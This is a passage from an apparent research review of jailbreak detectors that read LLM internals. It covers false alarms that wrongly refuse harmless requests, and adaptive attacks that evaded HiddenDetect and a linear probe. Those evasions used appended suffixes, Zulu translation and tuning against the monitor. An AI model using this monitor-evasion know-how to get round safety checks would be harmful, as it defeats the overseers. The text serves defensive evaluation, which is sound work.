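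The second part of that conclusion is weak for the best-performing measure. In Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and in Qwen it still had 0.929 at the last layer. The highest entropy anywhere in the prompt, which doesn't measure a trend, had an AUROC of 0.930 at Llama's first layer. Much of the separation may therefore come from superficial differences between the datasets.

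Prompt length is one possible explanation, because the researchers did not match the prompts for length. If the example above continued with four more tokens at 2, 1, 2 and 1, the share of downward steps would fall from 0.75 to 0.63, and the appendix version would rise from 0.125 to 0.31. Both scores move towards 0.5 even though the start of the prompt is the same, so a short prompt can look more harmful than a long one.

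The study also can't show that refusal words persist after a jailbreak. The harmful sets are mostly plain harmful requests, and the researchers did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma checkpoints they list are base versions, without the chat models' refusal training. Entropy doesn't depend on which words have the probability, so swapping the probabilities of "sorry" and "Sure" would leave it unchanged. The results show that prompts from these datasets differ in how a lens reading changes along the text, including in the middle layers.

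### When the score ranks harmless prompts as more harmful

The researchers then replaced the harmless prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests. Examples include a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

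An AUROC of 0.348 means that a random harmless prompt scores as more harmful than a random harmful one in about 65% of pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the two groups, but even complete overlap would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

The averages also hide large differences between the harmful sets. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.090 for StrongREJECT, a nearly complete reversal, while the average implies about 0.53 for AdvBench. Any cut-off that caught half of the StrongREJECT prompts would flag at least 82% of the harmless ones. (Half the harmful prompts would score above the cut-off and a fraction 1 − FPR of the harmless ones below it, so the AUROC must be at least 0.5 × (1 − FPR).) Prompt length could produce this reversal if JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are mostly shorter than StrongREJECT's.

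An AUROC far below 0.5 usually means a detector would work if its score were reversed. Here, reversing the score would raise the Llama average on JailbreakBench from 0.348 to 0.652 but cut the average on ordinary harmless prompts from 0.941 to 0.059. Neither scoring direction works for an operator who receives both kinds of request.

The choice of harmless prompts also involves judgement. One of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench is a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. A bank's security team might need such an email for a training exercise, but a criminal could use it unchanged. Some apparent false alarms on such sets are disagreements about whether a prompt should be labelled harmless.

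A small share of hard negatives barely affects the average. If 10% of harmless requests resembled JailbreakBench's and the rest resembled the ordinary sets, Llama's AUROC would be 0.9 × 0.941 + 0.1 × 0.348 = 0.88, which still looks respectable. But the score would be worse than guessing for people who work in medicine or security.

### How many alarms are correct

Most users of a chat assistant aren't attacking it, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the share of requests that are attacks, a:

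precision = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 98.8% of attacks while flagging 10% of harmless requests. SALO reached that detection rate on some attacks with a cut-off set to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Per 100,000 requests | FPR of 10% | FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, out of 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 99,900 | 9,990 | 100 |
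| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.0% | 49.7% |

When one request in 1,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 10%, about 101 of every 102 alarms are false. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this detector is 90% accurate, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

The second column is optimistic because a stricter cut-off would also miss more attacks. If detection fell to 60%, only 38% of the alarms would be correct.

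The first column may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because many of XSTest's harmless prompts are hard negatives. Suppose that 5% of harmless requests are like XSTest's, and that the detector flags 10% of these and 0.1% of the rest. The overall FPR is then about 0.6%, and 14% of alarms are correct, but the hard negatives account for 84% of the false alarms. A nurse who asked 20 such questions would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

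Attack formats can raise the false alarm rate much further. The rule for stopping answers early cut off 46.0% of harmless requests written in those formats.

Current test sets are too small to confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.1%. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.4%. Even a detector with no false alarms on all of them could have a true rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim of 0.1%, a detector would need to produce no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless prompts, and a convincing test would include thousands of harmless prompts that look harmful.

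### A good ranking with a weak cut-off

A pilot study from Dartmouth College shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu added optimised suffixes to 800 harmful requests and gave them to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Only 47 of the answers counted as harmful compliance. The detector averaged the vectors of the first eight answer tokens at layer 9, then compared the average's distance to known refusals with its distance to known harmful answers.

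On 14 held-out harmful answers and 226 held-out refusals, the detector's AUROC was 0.960, but its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.587. AUPRC is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the cut-off is lowered to catch more cases. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.058, so the detector was far better than chance, but many of its alarms were still wrong.

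Xu reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.481. These figures imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and raised 27 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms were correct. Harmful answers made up almost 6% of this test. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

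The exact figures mean little because there were only 14 positive cases. The false alarms were also fairly harmless, since they concerned harmful requests that the model had already refused, and stopping those answers would not have denied anyone legitimate help.

### Responding to an alarm

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens to a flagged request. The table uses the same 100,000 requests, on the assumption that a second check clears 99% of the harmless requests it receives and that a person needs two minutes to review a logged alarm.

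| Response | At an FPR of 10% | At an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | 9,990 harmless requests refused | 100 refused |
| Send it to a second check | 9,990 checked, 100 refused | 100 checked, 1 refused |
| Log it for human review | None refused, 336 hours of reading | None refused, 7 hours of reading |

Blocking requires the lowest false positive rate. At a rate of 10%, it makes sense only if stopping one attack matters more than avoiding about 101 wrongful refusals. An operator might accept that for requests about biological weapons, but is unlikely to for a general assistant. At 0.1%, stopping one attack need only matter about as much as avoiding one wrongful refusal. Blocking also has no benefit when the model would have refused the attack anyway.

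A detector can have a much higher FPR if it only triggers a second check, because a false alarm then mainly adds computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that sends a request to a second classifier only if its score falls between two cut-offs. The operator controls the extra computation by moving the cut-offs closer together or further apart.

The 99% in the table assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both react to words such as "deadly", the second might clear only 80% of the flagged requests, and 1,998 users with harmless requests would still get a refusal. The second check should therefore judge requests differently, for example by asking a language model directly whether the request is harmful. The models tested by Wang and colleagues answered that question correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each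 dataset, though the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and not hard negatives.

A high false positive rate is acceptable for logging only if nobody has to read every entry. An operator could review only accounts with repeated alarms, but a nurse or a security researcher would trigger them repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Logging is also better suited to finding patterns of misuse than to preventing a single dangerous reply, because it doesn't block the reply.

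An operator can also avoid a yes-or-no decision about each request. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence that tracks the entropy of the model's attention as it writes and uses sustained changes to control an adjustment to the residual stream. Harmless prompts also trigger some adjustment, so the paper uses the signal only to control the adjustment, not to judge whether a request is harmful. A small adjustment may leave most harmless answers intact, but it is riskier for harmless requests that look harmful, because the model may already be close to refusing them.

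## Attacks that also suppress the internal signal

Most tests of internal detectors use attacks aimed only at the model. An attacker who knows that a detector reads the middle layers can target both. This adaptive attack needs a single prompt that makes the model give the harmful answer while keeping the detector's score below its cut-off.

Ordinary attacks aren't designed to lower a detector's score, so a high detection rate may only mean that nobody tried to lower it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the difference with a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.933 on plain requests and blocked 89 of 100 harmful ones. When the attacker took the probe into account, the probe blocked none of 300 prompts, and 73% of the attempts produced a harmful answer, compared with 74% with no defence. Even the highest-scoring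 of those prompts was well below the cut-off, which was low enough to block 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts.

HiddenDetect, a monitor that looks for refusal words, did no better. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set its cut-off to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Its detection rate fell to almost zero. They estimate that 78% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and 90% of those on Vicuna-7B both got a harmful answer and escaped detection. The researchers were promoting a rival detector. Their formula for HiddenDetect also compares the refusal words with a layer's vector instead of its logits, so they may not have attacked exactly the published version, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

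### What can change inside the model

A monitor can miss an attack because the refusal words have disappeared, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. The model may also fail to recognise the harm, or the signal may move to layers or token positions that the monitor doesn't read. The table shows what three kinds of monitor could still detect in each case.

| Inside the model | Word-list monitor | Detector on whole activations | Check on the output |
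|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words disappear, harm is still represented | Misses it, unless the list includes harm words that remain | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| The model does not recognise the harm | Misses it | Catches it only if the input looks unusual | Can catch it if it understands the answer |
| The signal moves elsewhere | Misses it, unless it reads there | Can catch it if it reads there | Can catch it |

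The attack on HiddenDetect probably left some of the model's internal signal of harm intact. HiddenDetect reads only the last prompt position, and the attack added its text after the request, so anything the model had computed about harm at the request's positions was unchanged. A detector that read those positions might have caught the attack, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Hu and colleagues concede that SALO, their detector for middle-layer activations, depends on the model recognising the harm. SALO may miss a request if the model can't decode it, as can happen with Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. But a model that can't decode a request can't answer it either. The dangerous case is a model that can understand and answer a request but doesn't connect it with the kind of request it learned to refuse.

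Translation into a language that is rare in safety training may have a similar effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four internal detectors on four models with twelve families of published attacks. Excluding one suffix attack, they found nine cases in which a detector ranked a family well on a given model but caught less than 20% of it at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Eight of the nine involved requests translated into Zulu. The attackers had not adapted to the detectors, so in these eight cases translation alone was enough to get most of the requests past them.

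There is also evidence that the signal can return in later layers. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that the published JBShield defence failed against adaptive attacks. In Llama-3-8B, the attack prompts lay between harmless and harmful prompts along the refusal direction at layer 18, but had moved towards the harmful ones by layer 32, the last layer. A monitor that read only layer 18 could have missed this shift.

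An output check doesn't depend on any of these signals, because a successful attack has to produce harmful text. But attackers can adapt to it too. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a separate classifier that read both the prompt and the answer. It cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3% against an automated search that recombined stock sentences. A language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded in 19% of attempts against the guard, while trying only about a thirtieth as many candidates.

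Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of those attempts still failed against the guard model. However, 78% of attempts by the same kind of attacker failed with no defence, so the guard may have contributed little. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because the search against it started from prompts that the search with no guard had found.

### Whether the signal can be removed without destroying the request

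Hu and colleagues argue that the refusal signal is entangled with the harmful meaning of a request, so an attacker cannot suppress the signal without erasing that meaning. If this were true, adaptive attacks would fail, because a prompt that escaped the detector would no longer contain a harmful request.

The evidence comes from the 70 requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were also tested with ordinary GCG. The adaptive attacker had full access to the model, the detector and its cut-off. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

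| Out of 70 prompts | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by SALO | 69 (98.6%) | 59 (84.3%) |
| Harmful answer | 18 (25.7%) | 5 (7%) |
| Harmful answer and not flagged | 1 (1.4%) | 1 (1.4%) |

The paper's main text attributes the 7% figure to prompts losing their meaning when they evade detection, but the appendix shows that the figure covers all 70 prompts, whether or not SALO flagged them. Eleven prompts escaped SALO, and only one of them produced a harmful answer. The adaptive attacker therefore did no better than the ordinary one on the measure that matters, the share of prompts that both escape SALO and produce a harmful answer. With only one such case in 70, though, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 8%.

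The researchers call the loss of meaning semantic collapse. In their example, the model answered a request about manipulating financial markets with a confused reply about a programming tool. The reply still mentioned financial market manipulation, so the model had not lost the subject entirely.

Hu and colleagues' argument about attention also counts against their interpretation. Because the attack text came after the request, any signal the request had produced must have survived in all eleven evading prompts. The added text must have lowered SALO's score through its own positions or later ones, and it could have derailed the answer in the same way. On this reading, the attack had difficulty lowering the score without derailing the answer, which is a weaker finding than that the signal and the meaning are inseparable.

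The one prompt that succeeded asked for a review of a product the writer never used. The researchers call this a grey area and say that SALO's low score correctly reflects the model's own lack of resistance. That is reasonable for a fake review, but it makes the entanglement claim hard to test, because no result could contradict the claim if every evading prompt counts as either meaningless or not really harmful. Their explanation also suggests that SALO would offer little protection against a dangerous request that the model doesn't resist.

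The design of the test favoured the detector as well. The attack prioritised evading detection over getting harmful answers, so a low success rate is partly to be expected. Hu and colleagues could have made the test stronger by trying several balances between the two aims and reporting the one that produced the most undetected harmful answers. They also used only one family of attack and one model, and they were testing their own detector.

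Other results contradict the strong form of the entanglement claim. The attacks on Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe kept the wording of the harmful request, suppressed the probe's signal and still got harmful answers. The attack on HiddenDetect did much the same to a score based on refusal and harm words. An attacker can evidently remove the signal these monitors read while leaving the request intact. Neither study shows that an attacker could suppress the signal at every layer and position at once, so a weaker form of the claim could still be true for detectors that read more of the model.

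On Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the search found a prompt that evaded the probe for only 52 of 100 requests. With no defence in place, the attack had succeeded on just one of the other 48. They attribute the failures to the search running out of attempts on a model that was hard to attack, not to protection from the probe. If they are right, the result does not support the weaker form.

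### The detector rebuilt after JBShield

After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, at each of the last five token positions. They call the resulting 15 numbers a fingerprint.

RTV then measures how far a prompt's fingerprint f is from the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts and from those of 100 plain harmful ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together:

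d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is a group's average fingerprint and Σ is its covariance matrix. The score is the smaller of the two distances, and RTV flags a prompt that is unusually far from both groups.

Suppose RTV used a single number instead of 15, and that harmless prompts averaged 0.3 and harmful ones −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attack prompt at 0 is 3 standard deviations from the harmless average and 4 from the harmful one, so it scores 3, the smaller of the two distances. A plain harmful request at −0.45 scores 0.5. A cut-off of 2 would flag the attack and pass the plain request. RTV therefore relies on the model to refuse plain harmful requests, and would not stop one that the model accepted.

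RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts that had been optimised against JBShield. It flagged all of them at an FPR of 5% and 81% at an FPR of 1%. Because the prompts were not optimised against RTV, the result is weak evidence of how well RTV would detect prompts from an attacker who knew about it.

The researchers therefore also attacked RTV using full knowledge of its design and cut-off. Their two attacks succeeded on 4% and 7% of prompts, and each took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With 100 prompts per attack, the 95% confidence interval for the 7% rate is about 3% to 14%.

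In the SALO test, ten of the eleven prompts that evaded the detector produced no harmful answer. But every prompt that escaped RTV also got past the model's refusal, so evading an internal detector does not inevitably cause a loss of meaning.

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's robustness to a conflict between the attacker's aims. They argue that suppressing the refusal lowers the alignment at layer 18, while looking harmless requires it to be high. Their own measurements do not fit this well. Harmless prompts had positive alignment and plain harmful ones had negative alignment, so both aims should require higher values. RTV may instead be robust because it is hard to match 15 numbers at once.

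Reading several layers also mattered less than RTV's design suggests. With layer 18 alone, RTV still caught 97.6% of the attacks on JBShield. At that layer, the attack had mostly given the signal a value that was unusual for either group, rather than hiding it.

An attacker may not need to adapt to RTV, which caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR and 72% of those from AutoDAN. It caught every Zulu and Base64 prompt, but the test included no harmless prompts in those formats, so it is unclear whether RTV detected the harm or the format. The detector's designers ran both adaptive attacks, which were suffix attacks on a single model.

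### What a fair test reports

The main result of an adaptive test should be the joint rate, the share of all attempts that both produce a harmful answer and escape detection. Researchers have to count this prompt by prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses, which is correct only if success and evasion are independent. In the ordinary attack on SALO, multiplying would give 25.7% × 1.4% = 0.4%, but the actual joint rate was 1.4%.

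A high block rate can be misleading for the same reason. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes were almost the same as with no defence (a correlation of 0.965).

The joint rate also has to be measured on the whole system that an operator would deploy. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards on Vicuna, without the guard model. Separate tests of each safeguard suggested that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests, but they succeeded on 57% against the combined system.

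People should check a sample of the answers, since automatic judges can err in either direction. In an audit by Tehabsim and colleagues, only 3 of 40 answers that a judge had marked as harmful contained harm that someone could act on. In a sample of 618 answers chosen mainly for being difficult, Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator marked 494 as harmful, compared with 402 under the automatic labels.

The test should fix the false positive rate (FPR) in advance and confirm it on realistic traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues examined MTK, a detector proposed by Zhang and colleagues that tracks from layer to layer whether a prompt's nearest neighbours are known harmless or harmful prompts. A cut-off meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 12% to 27% of those from real users, depending on the model. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one suffix attack's prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.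 At a target FPR of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even when the attacks were not adapted to evade them.

A joint rate means little unless testers also report what the attacker could see and what resources they had. Full access to the model and detector is a suitable worst case for public models, but users of a commercial service usually see only its answers. Some attackers with full access can change the model's input vectors directly instead of only choosing words. Derya and Sunar did not try this against RTV, but they note that earlier researchers used it to get past Mahalanobis detectors.

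Attack budgets should be comparable across tests. The adaptive attack on SALO used about a twelfth of the maximum number of search steps allowed against RTV, so the two robustness figures don't show which detector is more robust. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses the budget as the expected cost in dollars of finding a jailbreak that works across many requests. Where the testers found none, they reported a lower bound, such as 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200, instead of calling the model secure.

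Defences need to be tested against several attack families because a defence can be strong against one and useless against another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a ready-made suffix and none of the fluent ones. The guard model's 3% would have looked like near-complete protection if they had tested only the first family.

Finally, someone other than the developers should run the attacks. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues, using a cut-off based on real users' prompts, found that MTK caught only 2.6% of attempts with one published attack on the same model, even though the attack had not been adapted to evade it. They also reran the detector with 50 random seeds, which determine the reference prompts and other random choices. The released version's seeds gave the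 best average AUROC on three of the four models and the second best on the other. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds, but a single published run could not have shown how favourable the seeds were.
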